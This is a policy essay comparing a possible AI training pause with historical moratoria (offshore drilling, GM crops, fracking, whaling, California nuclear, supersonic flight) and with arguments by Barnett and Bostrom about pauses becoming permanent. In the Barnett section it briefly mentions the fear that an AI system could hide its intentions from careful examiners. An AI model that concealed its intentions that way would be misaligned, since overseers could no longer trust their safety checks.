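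An organized group could have a stake in the work without having a stake in finishing it, depending largely on how it earned its money. The preferences below follow from incentives alone, since nobody has yet seen these groups in a pause.

| Group | Income during a pause | Income after a restart | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors of chips and data centres | Steady contracts | Little, unless monitoring continues | A longer pause |
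| Firms that test models before release | Little, with few new models to test | Fees for each new model | An early restart |
| Safety staff at developers | Salaries, and shares that may have lost value | Salaries, and shares that may recover | An early restart, despite their worries |
| Researchers on public grants | Grants | Uncertain | More research, whether or not it settles anything |

People also act on their beliefs, so if a researcher who depended on grants argued that the tests were not yet good enough, an official would find it hard to tell whether the objection was sincere or self-serving.

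Evaluators who want AI development to restart could be as dangerous as inspectors who don't. Private auditors have failed in this way before. Landy and Levin recount that Congress failed to protect the integrity of company audits, and that the resulting fraud led to the collapse of Enron and other large corporations. If AI developers chose and paid their own evaluators, those known to be strict would lose customers, and the preparation completed during the pause might be of little use.

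A pause would also give some companies a reason to prolong it. An inspection company that earned $10 million a year from a pause would lose $40 million if the pause ended after four years instead of eight. A government could remove that incentive by guaranteeing the company four years of monitoring work at the same rate after a restart. The work would also be useful, because inspectors who already knew the data centres could check that developers kept to the conditions of the restart.

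## Testing the pause against an economic shock: offshore drilling and GMO approvals

Companies that want to weaken a moratorium do best with details that few voters notice, but an economic shock can turn voters against the restriction. Three moratoria came under economic pressure. The American ban on new offshore drilling expired after petrol prices rose, the European Union's halt to approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops ended after a trade complaint, and England's fracking ban, which a government lifted during an energy crisis, returned five weeks later.

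### How the offshore ban lapsed

The ban began as a line in a spending bill. For fiscal year 1982, Congress forbade the Interior Department to spend money on leasing 736,000 acres of seabed off northern and central California. Companies can't drill in federal waters without a lease, so stopping the lease sales blocked new drilling there.

Congress renewed the ban every year but kept changing how much area it covered. It applied to 35 million acres in 1983, 8 million from 1986 to 1988, and 84 million in 1990 (Hagerty, 2010, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*). After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in March 1989, members voted for the first time to also restrict the work that comes before a lease sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Moratorium No Threat*.

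In June 1990, President George H. W. Bush added a separate ban under his own powers. It closed almost all of the California coast, along with Washington, Oregon, southwest Florida and part of the North Atlantic, until after 2000. President Clinton later extended it to 2012. Where the two bans overlapped, either was enough to prevent leasing.

Petrol rose from about $3 a gallon in early 2008 to $4.08 by the middle of June. Pew Research Center's *Gas Prices Pump Up Support for Drilling* shows how quickly opinion followed. In February, 35% of Americans thought energy exploration, including drilling and new power plants, was a more important priority than conservation and regulation. By late June 47% did, and the share who put conservation first had fallen from 55% to 45%. Conservation had consistently come first for the previous seven years.

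Politicians acted at about the same time. In mid-June John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, called for an end to the ban, and President George W. Bush joined him. On 14 July Bush lifted the presidential ban that his father had imposed. The congressional ban still kept companies from getting leases, but Congress was now solely responsible for blocking them, less than four months before an election.

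Democrats controlled both houses and looked for another way to address high prices. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf* describes two bills that would have denied new leases to companies that weren't developing the ones they already held. Each won a majority in the House but fell short of the two-thirds that a fast-track procedure required. On 30 September, Congress passed a stopgap law to keep the government running but left out the usual wording on drilling, and the ban expired that day.

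The offshore drilling ban lasted only as long as each year's spending law, so the House, the Senate and the president had to agree to renew it every year. Any one of them could end it by refusing, without a repeal vote. Renewal had been routine for 26 years, but in 2008 the White House threatened to veto a spending bill that contained the ban. Democrats would have had to risk a government shutdown weeks before an election to defend a policy that had just lost its lead in the polls.

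In 2006 Congress had closed most of the eastern Gulf of Mexico to drilling until 2022, in a separate law that needed no yearly renewal. That closure survived the same petrol prices, Congress and president. Its opponents would have had to pass a new law to end it, and they did not manage to. The legal form probably wasn't the only reason it survived, since Florida's politicians defended it and the industry had received something in return. Carrigan notes in *Reform in Real Time* that the 2006 law also required officials to offer 8.3 million acres elsewhere in the Gulf, nearly 70% of which had been closed to drilling.

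The shock was short. Oil reached record prices in the summer of 2008 but fell below $40 a barrel by the end of the year. In March 2009 Congress passed a full spending law without the ban, although Democrats now held the presidency as well as both houses. Once the ban was gone, its supporters, rather than its opponents, needed a majority to change the law.

### What 26 years had prepared

The congressional ban mainly kept oil rigs away from particular coasts, and it set no work to be finished before drilling could begin. The presidential ban of 1990 was closer to an AI pause. In the statement published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), Bush said the delay in the North Atlantic would allow time for studies of the area's oil and environment. Leasing off Washington and Oregon was to wait for a series of environmental studies. An accompanying fact sheet called for immediate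 steps to improve the ability of industry and government to respond to oil spills.

That ability was tested on 20 April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. Its January 2011 report found that crews had used the same tools as in 1989: floating barriers, chemical dispersants and skimmers that collect oil from the surface. These had only limited effect.

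The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 authorized up to $28 million a year for research on oil spills, but Congress never provided even half of that in a year. According to a draft paper by the commission's staff, *Response/Clean-Up Technology Research & Development and the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, the four main agencies received about $10 million a year on average from 1992. Over 19 years, that comes to roughly $190 million of the $532 million authorized, or 36%.

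Research funding fell at several agencies, which the average doesn't show. The Coast Guard's budget for spill research fell from $5.6 million in 1993 to $500,000 in 2007, and stayed there until the disaster. The Environmental Protection Agency's fell from $2.5 million a year to less than $1 million. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which played a major part in the response to the spill, had funded no such research since 2007. A committee of agencies admitted in 1997 that most of the knowledge and technology gaps from 1990 remained, and then did not update its research plan for more than a decade.

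Congress had meant to protect this money by drawing it from a special fund for oil spills. But two months after the Oil Pollution Act, Congress passed a budget law that capped each agency's total spending, including money from that fund. Spill research then had to compete for money with everything else each agency did.

Industry followed a similar course. After the Exxon Valdez spill, oil companies created the non-profit Marine Spill Response Corporation and gave it $30–35 million for five years of research. The corporation closed the research programme when the five years ended. The commission's staff also found that the value of its equipment fell from about $325 million in 1990 to $113 million in 2008.

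Supervision did not keep up either. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had 55 inspectors in 1985 and 58 about two decades later, while the number of producing deepwater wells rose from 65 to more than 600. Carrigan counted 22 congressional hearings from 1982 to 1995 where the agency's staff testified and offshore regulation was a substantial topic, but only one from 1996 to 2009, which was mostly about drilling on land.

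The moratorium did not cause these failures. The well that blew out was in a part of the Gulf that had stayed open to drilling throughout the moratorium, and the commission blamed complacency, weak regulation and mistakes by the companies. But the moratorium gave nobody a reason to fund research on spills, and it may have weakened the pressure for it, since the states most afraid of a spill already had the protection they wanted.

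The ban did hold back preparation in one respect. Hagerty reports that the yearly spending bans covered scientific studies as well as leasing. Opponents of drilling had reason to stop these studies because a finished study could help a lease sale go ahead. Funding for the Interior Department's environmental research on offshore drilling peaked at about $55 million in 1976 and was below $20 million for most of the 1990s and 2000s. Drafters of an AI pause could make the same mistake by defining prohibited research so broadly that it includes the experiments needed to test safety methods.

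The work had been feasible, as engineers developed several promising tools in the months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, including beach-cleaning machines and systems that release dispersant at the seabed. The urgency soon faded, however. Carrigan found that the New York Times and the Washington Post ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but that coverage was approaching its old level by August. In Gallup polls, respondents favored economic growth over environmental protection by 15 points just before the spill and by 18 points a year later.

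### Drilling after the lapse

Almost no drilling followed the end of the ban. The Interior Department has sold no leases off the Atlantic or Pacific coast since 2008. It planned a sale off Virginia, but the Obama administration cancelled it after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

According to the Congressional Research Service, government analysts projected that opening the closed areas would add only 200,000 barrels a day by 2020, about 4% of American output at the time, with no significant effect on prices. The drilling that voters called for in 2008 could not have made petrol noticeably cheaper that year or for many years afterwards. This suggests that an economic shock can end a moratorium even when lifting it won't ease the shock.

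The dispute over coastal drilling continues. In 2020 President Trump extended the closure of most of the eastern Gulf to 2032. His second administration wants to sell leases off California again, and Oil & Gas 360's *Trump Administration advances new California oil lease plans* (2026) reported in July that the plans were moving forward. In August a local congressman, Jimmy Panetta, met officials and business leaders at the Monterey Bay Aquarium to restate their opposition, according to Monterey County NOW's *Panetta, local officials prepare for next round of offshore oil and gas*. Coastal opposition has thus continued for 18 years after the ban ended and has prevented much of the drilling that the ban would have prevented.

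Companies also have to want the leases. In 2026 the war with Iran pushed oil to its highest price in four years, and the government offered 81 million acres in the Gulf. Twelve companies bid on about 0.4% of that area, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026). Bikales (2026) reported in *Interior raises $82.7M in Gulf oil and gas lease sale* that the auction raised $82.7 million, apparently the second-weakest result in the Gulf since at least 2013. Offshore wells are slow and expensive to develop, and shale fields on land offer a quicker return.

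AI developers would face fewer obstacles than oil companies did when the offshore drilling ban ended. An offshore field can take a decade to produce oil after a lease sale, so opponents had years to organize and a new president had time to cancel plans. If an AI pause lapsed the same way, a developer with idle chips could begin training within days and might have a more capable model within months, leaving little time to restore the pause.

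### The European halt on GM crops

The European moratorium, by contrast, had a stated condition for ending. The EU approved its last GM product under the old rules in October 1998. Approvals then stopped without a law, because national governments had to vote on each application and enough of them refused. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new authorizations until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them from farm to shop.

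The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed such rules in July 2001. A stricter law on releasing GM organisms into the environment had already passed that March. In May 2003, with the labelling rules close to adoption, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the halt was an illegal barrier to their exports. American officials estimated the loss in maize sales alone at about $300 million a year.

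The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules in September 2003, and they took effect in April 2004. Food with more than 0.9% GM material in any ingredient now needed a label, and companies had to keep records of where the material came from. On 19 May 2004 the Commission approved imports of Bt11 sweetcorn, a maize that makes its own insecticide, ending the moratorium. The WTO's panel did not rule until September 2006. It found that the EU had caused undue delay in handling applications, but it did not decide whether GM food was safe.

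These dates help separate the two possible causes. The Commission proposed the rules almost two years before the trade complaint, so the complaint can't explain why the work began. The approval came a month after the rules took effect and more than two years before the ruling. If trade pressure had been the only cause, the EU could have waited for the ruling, as governments in trade disputes often do.

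However, most of the five governments that had demanded the rules still opposed Bt11 when ministers voted on it in April 2004, even though the rules were complete. Neither side had the majority it needed, so EU procedure passed the decision to the Commission, which approved the maize. The Commission had to answer for the EU in the trade dispute, and another year of delay would have made its case harder to defend. Most plausibly, the finished rules gave the Commission a good reason to restart approvals, and the trade complaint gave it a reason to do so promptly.

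The European moratorium on GMO approvals is a fairly encouraging example for an AI pause. The governments that imposed it named specific preparatory work, an institution that could draft laws was responsible for that work, and it was finished about four years later. Research on oil spills had a nominal budget, but nothing depended on its results. In Europe, companies that wanted approvals had to wait for the rules, so even opponents of the moratorium had a reason to want the work finished.

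The rules let shoppers see what they were buying, but did not settle whether GM crops should be grown in Europe. Many supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products and did not want to sell food with the new label. Governments remained deadlocked over cultivation, and some banned crops that the EU had already approved. Companies began to give up. In 2012 BASF stopped selling its Amflora potato in Europe, two years after winning approval for it, and in 2013 Monsanto said it would withdraw most of its applications to grow new crops there.

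In 2015 the EU let member states refuse GM cultivation without having to prove a danger to health or the environment. Seventeen countries and parts of two others soon did so. The only GM crop that European farmers still grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, before the halt, and most of it is in Spain. But European livestock eat large quantities of GM soya imported from the Americas. Exporters had pressed for access to the European market and largely got it. No comparable group pressed as hard for European farmers to plant the crops.

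New genomic techniques include editing a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the GM rules. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on the terms of a new law for these plants. Those with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the GM rules, though their seeds would need a label. Plants with more complex changes would stay under those rules, and countries could still refuse to grow them. The agreement came 27 years after the last approval of 1998, and it reopens cultivation only for the plants that are hardest to distinguish from ordinary ones.

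### England's fracking ban

Fracking means pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack rock and release the gas inside. In August 2019 it caused a magnitude 2.9 tremor near Blackpool, in northwest England. The government stopped fracking across England that November and said it could not resume without compelling new evidence that it was safe. The Conservatives repeated the promise in their manifesto for the December election, which they won.

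Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused a much larger energy shock than the American one of 2008, and European gas prices reached record highs that August. Liz Truss became prime minister in September and lifted the fracking ban on the 22nd. On the same day, the government published a British Geological Survey review, which found that scientists still could not reliably forecast tremors caused by fracking. The government's own evidence therefore showed that the condition for ending the moratorium had not been met.

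On 19 October the opposition Labour Party forced a vote on fracking in the House of Commons. Truss's managers told Conservative members to treat it as a test of confidence in the government, then gave them contradictory instructions. The government won the vote amid chaos and Truss resigned the next day, though she had already lost support mainly because of a disastrous budget. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the ban within two days of taking office. No company had fracked a well while the ban was lifted.

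The ban's legal form can't explain why it survived. It was a ministerial policy that a prime minister could lift with an announcement, which made it easier to remove than the American ban. But it was as easy to restore as to lift, and Conservative MPs had strong reasons to want it back. Many represented the rural areas where drilling would take place, all had stood on the manifesto promise, and polls showed more people against fracking than for it.

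Voters also had little to gain from lifting the fracking ban. Kwasi Kwarteng, who became Truss's chancellor, had written earlier that year that English shale gas could not lower European prices any time soon. The same was true of American offshore oil in 2008. But two weeks before lifting the ban, Truss had announced a cap on what households would pay for each unit of energy, with the government covering the difference, so people had help with their bills whether or not anyone drilled for gas.

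### What an equivalent shock to an AI pause would be

The cases differ most in what it took to keep each moratorium going and in who stood to gain from ending it.

| Moratorium | Source of pressure | What keeping it required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore drilling | Petrol up by more than a third in months | A new law every year | Lapsed; almost no drilling followed |
| EU approvals of GM crops | Trade complaint by three exporting countries | Enough governments refusing, and a Commission willing to wait | Imports resumed; cultivation stayed rare |
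| English fracking | Record gas prices | No action by ministers | Lifted for five weeks, then restored |

Drivers saw the price of petrol on every high street and could easily connect it with a ban on drilling. An AI pause would have no obvious equivalent. Existing AI products would stay on sale during a pause on training, and might even become cheaper as companies put their training chips to other uses.

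The most likely shock is a fall in investment and share prices. If a pause led the four largest technology companies to cancel half of the $740 billion they planned to spend in 2026, the loss would be $370 billion a year, a little over 1% of the American economy. Some of that money is spent on imported equipment and foreign data centres, so the domestic effect would be smaller. For comparison, Americans bought about 138 billion gallons of petrol in 2008, so an extra $1.08 a gallon for a full year would have cost them $149 billion, almost exactly 1% of the economy at that time.

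By this rough measure the two shocks are similar in size, but they would affect people differently. Higher petrol prices hit nearly every household at once. A collapse in AI investment would first hit shareholders, construction workers and suppliers, then spread through pension savings and lower tax receipts. Many voters might have little sympathy for technology companies, but if unemployment rose during a pause, the companies would blame the pause whatever the real cause, and their explanation would be easy to understand.

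Ending an AI pause would also seem to bring visible economic results sooner than ending a drilling ban. Share prices could jump on the day of the announcement, years before anyone knew whether the new models were profitable or safe. A president facing an election would find that hard to resist, so in this respect an AI pause may be more vulnerable than the offshore ban was.

Public support would give a pause limited protection. Suppose 60% of voters supported the pause and 35% opposed it. A swing as large as the one Pew measured in 2008 would cut the margin by 22 points, leaving 49% in favor and 46% opposed. A politician who wanted to end the pause would then no longer risk much by trying. If the pause also depended on a yearly spending law, its opponents could end it by refusing to renew it, as they did with the offshore ban.

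Other emergencies could have a similar effect. In a severe pandemic, a developer might argue that a larger model could design a treatment, and patients' families would be far more sympathetic campaigners than investors. Bush's 1990 drilling ban let the president reopen any area if national security required it, and the fact sheet gave interrupted oil supplies as an example of what might justify a change. An AI pause would probably need an emergency exemption, but if it were worded as broadly as Bush's, a president could end most of the pause without asking Congress. A narrower exemption could allow one training run for a named purpose, under inspection, and leave the general limit in place.

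The English case suggests planning relief before announcing a pause. A government could plan wage support for laid-off construction workers, or loans for suppliers that had borrowed to build data centres. Replacing a fifth of the $370 billion in lost spending for one year would cost $74 billion, nearly 900 times the $84 million a year that IFP thinks CAISI needs for its testing work. A government that budgeted only for preparatory work like this testing would therefore cover a very small part of what it might take to keep a pause in force through a recession.

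## Checking for the opposite failure: moratoria that outlast their reasons

The American offshore drilling ban ended before anyone had used it to prepare for a spill. A moratorium can also fail by outlasting the reason for it, as Europe's restrictions on growing GM crops arguably have. In an AI pause, researchers might finish their preparations and governments might still not allow development to restart.

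A moratorium with no end date continues until somebody decides to lift it, and for an official, lifting it is riskier than waiting. An official who lifts it is easy to blame if something goes wrong, but if a safe restart comes ten years late, few of the people who would have benefited will know what they missed.

Vetoes add to the delay. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that a policy becomes harder to change as more people have to agree. Suppose four bodies must approve a restart, and each has a 70% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is only 24%.

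People also adapt to a moratorium. Inspectors earn a living from it, campaigners raise money to defend it, and companies invest in alternatives. The skills needed to resume may also disappear. Georgia Power completed two reactors at its Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate, partly because American builders had little recent experience. AI researchers who changed fields during a long pause would leave a similar gap. Safety testing would suffer too, since it needs people who know how to train large models.

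### Commercial whaling

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, and nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), an organization of governments, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. The main official reason was that scientists did not know enough about whale numbers to say how many animals whalers could safely kill. The commission was to assess the stocks by 1990 and then consider other limits.

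The scientists completed their part of the work slightly late. Five teams designed rival methods for setting catches, and the IWC's scientific committee tested them on simulated whale populations, including some for which the data were badly wrong. The winning method needs only estimates of current numbers and records of past catches. It allows no hunting of a population that has fallen below 54% of its estimated original size.

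In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the method, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later the commission accepted it, but decided that whaling could not resume until members also agreed on an inspection system. Talks on inspection broke down in 2006.

The worry about inspection was serious. In the early 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 more whales than they had reported. But some governments opposed all commercial whaling, so they had little reason to help complete a scheme that would permit it.

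Lifting the moratorium on commercial whaling takes a three-quarters majority in the International Whaling Commission. In 2024 the commission passed a resolution supporting the moratorium by 37 votes to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. If the same 49 governments had voted on ending it, 13 could have blocked the change. The rule also makes other large changes difficult. At the same meeting, a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic narrowly missed the three-quarters threshold, according to the campaign group OceanCare's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium*.

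The latest attempt to reopen the question failed in October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, with four co-sponsors, proposed a discussion of "sustainable use" that could have led back to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day of the meeting. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially. OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* links its position to Japanese aid, which the country's commissioner put at more than $200 million over two decades.

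The moratorium's supporters now give reasons that a catch limit can't address. Many think harpooning whales is cruel, or value whales more for tourism and their role in the ocean ecosystem. The commission's priorities have also changed. Parsons (2026) writes in *The evolution of the International Whaling Commission* that conservation now matters to its members at least as much as the old dispute over quotas. ORCA's *Whales at a Crossroads* (2026) describes the commission's work on entanglement in fishing gear, collisions with ships, underwater noise and pollution.

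The original reason for the whaling moratorium still applies to some species. North Atlantic right whales are close to extinction, while many humpback populations have recovered strongly. A government that objects to killing whales at all can consistently support the ban for both, but no scientific review could have persuaded it to lift the ban. Someone designing an AI pause could check for this problem before the pause begins by asking each supporter what result would persuade them to accept a restart.

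The main users of the finished method have been countries that still hunt whales. Norway isn't bound by the moratorium because it formally objected to it. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and sets its quotas with a less cautious version of the method. Japan left the commission in 2019 to hunt in its own waters and says it uses the method too. An AI pause could have a similar result if countries outside the agreement used safety research from the pause to build more powerful systems while the members kept waiting.

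### New nuclear plants in California

California's ban began in 1976, when the environmental movement was becoming a political force there. The law, quoted in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, exempted existing reactors. It barred new ones until the state's energy commission found that there was a demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste and reported that finding to the Legislature.

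California's official reason for the law was to protect electricity customers, who might have to pay for plants that ran out of places to put their used fuel. The state defended the law on that ground because only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, and the Supreme Court accepted the argument in 1983.

Preparation continued for decades on a large scale. In 1982 Congress promised that the Energy Department would start taking used fuel by 1998, and charged nuclear utilities a fee to pay for disposal. In 1987 it chose a single site to investigate, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government spent about $15 billion on the project before the Obama administration abandoned it amid opposition from Nevada. Congress has not found another site. In June 2026 two California Democrats complained at a hearing that their colleagues were still avoiding the decision, according to E&E News'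 *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026).

California's moratorium could end only after work that the state could not do itself. The companies that might have wanted to build reactors couldn't do it either, and the federal government lost little if California went without reactors. Finland has built a deep repository for used fuel, but that doesn't satisfy the law, which requires American approval. An American AI pause that could end only after China had accepted a verification system would have the same weakness.

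For years the ban probably prevented little, since hardly anyone was starting new reactors in states that allowed them. That has begun to change as demand for electricity grows. In 2022 Governor Gavin Newsom delayed the closure of Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant (Insurance Journal, 2026). In early 2026 Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced a bill to allow new reactor designs that the federal government had already licensed. E&E News' *Q&A* with one of the bill's backers called the moratorium a "third rail" of environmental politics.

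By early May, lawmakers had turned the bill into a request for a study of the costs, reliability, emissions and waste of advanced reactors, leaving the ban in place, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* reports that opponents of the original bill included the Sierra Club's California branch and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

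Supporters of the ban still point to nuclear waste. They told Davis Vanguard (2026) that coastal communities such as San Onofre have tons of it and that the country is hardly closer to a solution than in 1976. They have added newer arguments, including the Trump administration's weakening of federal safety oversight and the progress of geothermal power and batteries. The Independent Institute, a think tank, argues for repeal in *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) on the grounds that the state needs dependable electricity.

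California's ban has therefore not outlasted its stated reason, which still stands although it was expected to be removed within a few years. Other states have rewritten the condition instead. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* describes how New Jersey and Kentucky changed their requirements for permanent disposal, while eight states still have general moratoria. So far, states that wanted reactors have found a way around the missing repository without waiting for it to be completed.

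### Supersonic flight over land

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested sonic booms on the public in the 1960s and early 1970s, and people complained strongly. In 1973 it prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. The history in the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) shows that the agency objected to the noise rather than to speed itself. Researchers could not say how loud a boom people would accept, and no technology could reliably keep booms from reaching the ground. The FAA thought supersonic flight over land might become possible, so it allowed special permits for testing.

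The agency's later work on noise rules moved slowly. It asked for information in 1986, proposed takeoff and landing limits for supersonic aircraft in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told it to try again. It made another proposal in 2020, then decided to work through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, on a worldwide standard. Thirty-four years after its 1986 request, it still had no final rule on the noise of new supersonic airliners.

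Engineers, meanwhile, found a way to keep the boom from reaching the ground. If an aircraft flies at the right height and not too far above the speed of sound, the atmosphere bends the shock waves upward before they reach the surface. NASA measured the effect, and the aircraft company Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. A year later, the agency proposed replacing it with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on a boom's pressure at ground level.

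Part of the evidence for that limit comes from a 1980 government study of Concorde's sonic booms. The study was 45 years old when Trump gave the order. Research alone had not led anyone to revise the rule, but it made the revision much easier to justify once a company had an aircraft to sell and a president wanted American manufacturers to lead the market. The FAA lists growing commercial interest among its reasons for acting.

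The ban was still in force in early December 2026 because the FAA had not issued a final rule. The House had passed a bill in March to allow quiet supersonic flight (Office of Congressman Troy Nehls, *House Passes Nehls’ Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight*, 2026), and a Senate committee later approved its own version. Even after repeal, manufacturers would need noise limits for takeoff and landing, which the president's order requires by June 2027.

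People may still want the FAA's 1973 ban on supersonic flight for reasons that had little to do with the decision at the time, such as the extra fuel supersonic aircraft burn. The original concern about sonic booms remains valid for aircraft whose booms reach the ground, but it no longer justifies banning quiet ones. The ban covered those only because the FAA limited speed instead of noise.

An AI pause could easily repeat this mistake. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would limit the computation used in training, which is easier to measure than danger. If researchers learned to make a large system safe, the limit would still prohibit it, and someone would have to persuade the member governments to change the rule.

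### The same fear about AI

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that works on automating jobs with AI, argued in 2023 that a temporary AI pause could become indefinite. He estimated a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

Barnett's central argument is that a company required to prove its AI system safe probably could not do so in six months, and perhaps not in decades, because many people fear that a system could hide its intentions even from careful examiners. Governments would then extend the pause by default. A growing overhang would make them more nervous about a restart, and people who opposed AI because of jobs, or who simply preferred things as they were, would help keep the pause in place.

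Barnett also appeals to history. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, but other moratoria became lasting bans. One of his examples is Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023.

The German example is weaker than it looks because the phase-out was a deliberate choice. Parliament voted for it within months, and an earlier government had passed a similar law in 2002. By contrast, nobody revised the supersonic rule for decades. Another of Barnett's examples, the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, collapsed in 1961, two years before the treaty he treats as its continuation. Pauses sometimes become permanent, but we can't reliably estimate how often from this history.

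Barnett worries most about what an indefinite pause would require. In 2023 he put the cost of a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, at around $1 million. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same run would cost about $60,000 after a decade. Governments would then have to watch many more people, and Barnett feared they would build a global police state. He therefore objects partly to the enforcement, which might do lasting damage even if the pause later ended.

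The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, makes a related warning. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. They fall roughly into three periods:

| Period | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| During the campaign | No catastrophe comes and the people who warned of one lose credibility; rivalry between countries grows; some campaigners turn to violence and AI becomes a polarized issue; AI companies close ranks, and safety researchers lose money and influence |
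| While the pause is in force | Rules create paperwork without reducing danger; development moves to other places; an exemption moves it to the military; countries cheat or accuse each other of cheating; a recession makes people more hostile; existing dangers last longer; enforcement makes governments more authoritarian |
| Later | People decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a useful one; an overhang produces a sudden jump; the pause becomes a "permaban" |

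Bostrom offers these as possibilities, without giving probabilities. Several are forms of decay, such as box-ticking that displaces real safety work. The last is the opposite, in which a pause meant to be short stays in place until people have given up superintelligence for good, perhaps without a formal decision.

Bostrom thinks this would be a tragedy because he expects a well-behaved superintelligence to cure diseases and ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, provided it doesn't kill everyone. If x is the chance that it does, building it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. The model counts only people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but acknowledges that counting them can make very long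 delays worthwhile.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, which makes some delay worthwhile. These figures from the paper assume a 50% risk at the start. The last column discounts future benefits by 3% a year.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay, all years count equally | Best delay, later years count less |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
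| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 1% | None | 29.1 years |
| 0.1% | None | 142.3 years |
| 0% | None | Never build it |

When safety research is quick, people who count all years equally and people who care more about the near future both favour waiting for a few years. When it is slow, the first group would stop waiting, because the delay gains them almost nothing. The second group would rather keep what they have, and their best delay grows to more than a century. A decline in safety research would thus give some people a reason to end the pause and others a reason to make it permanent.

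### The case for a long halt

Whether a moratorium has outlasted its reason depends on what the reason was, and some supporters of a long halt would not regard its persistence as a failure. If the safeguards that Scher and colleagues require still did not exist after 30 years, a treaty that remained in force would be working as they intended.

They can also argue that ending a pause too early is a worse mistake than ending it too late, because a government can lift an overlong pause but nobody can undo human extinction. A long halt also need not mean giving up the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence.

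For those who die while waiting, however, the delay can't be undone. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Superintelligence would save them only if it arrived safely and its medicine worked quickly, and nobody knows whether either would happen. The argument that a pause can be reversed is stronger for humanity as a whole than for people alive today. It also depends on governments lifting the pause once the danger had passed, and the whaling case gives some reason to doubt that they would.

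Those who want a long halt can reply that AI would be much harder to keep banned than whale meat. Companies and governments expect enormous profits and military power from AI, so they would press for a restart far more strongly than whalers or aircraft makers did. This is a fair point against Barnett, and it makes a forgotten AI pause unlikely. But an accident serious enough to cause a pause might leave voters unwilling to risk another accident.

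### How a pause can persist while preparation decays

A pause can last longer because safety research slows down. Suppose it continues until researchers finish a fixed amount of safety work. If their effort halves every h years, they can never complete more than h ÷ 0.693, or about 1.44h, years of work at the original rate, so a pause that requires more than that would never end.

A small change in how fast safety work declines can determine whether the pause ever ends. If the rate of work halves every three years, the total can never exceed 4.3 years of work at the full rate. If the researchers need five, they never finish, and the pause becomes permanent although nobody has chosen that. If the rate halves every four years, they finish after nearly 12 years. If it halves every nine, as the American hospital grants did, they finish after a little over six.

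The American waste programme broadly followed this course. California's ban stayed in force because federal work had stalled, leaving the ban's condition unmet. In whaling, by contrast, the scientific work was complete but the willingness to negotiate faded, so money for research would not have helped.

When interest fades, the legal default determines whether a moratorium lasts too long or ends too early. A moratorium that continues until someone meets a condition lasts longer, while one that needs regular renewal, like the offshore ban, can lapse with the work unfinished.

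With even a small permanent staff, researchers would eventually finish the work. If effort fell with a half-life of three years but levelled off at a tenth of its original rate, the five years of work would take about 13 years.

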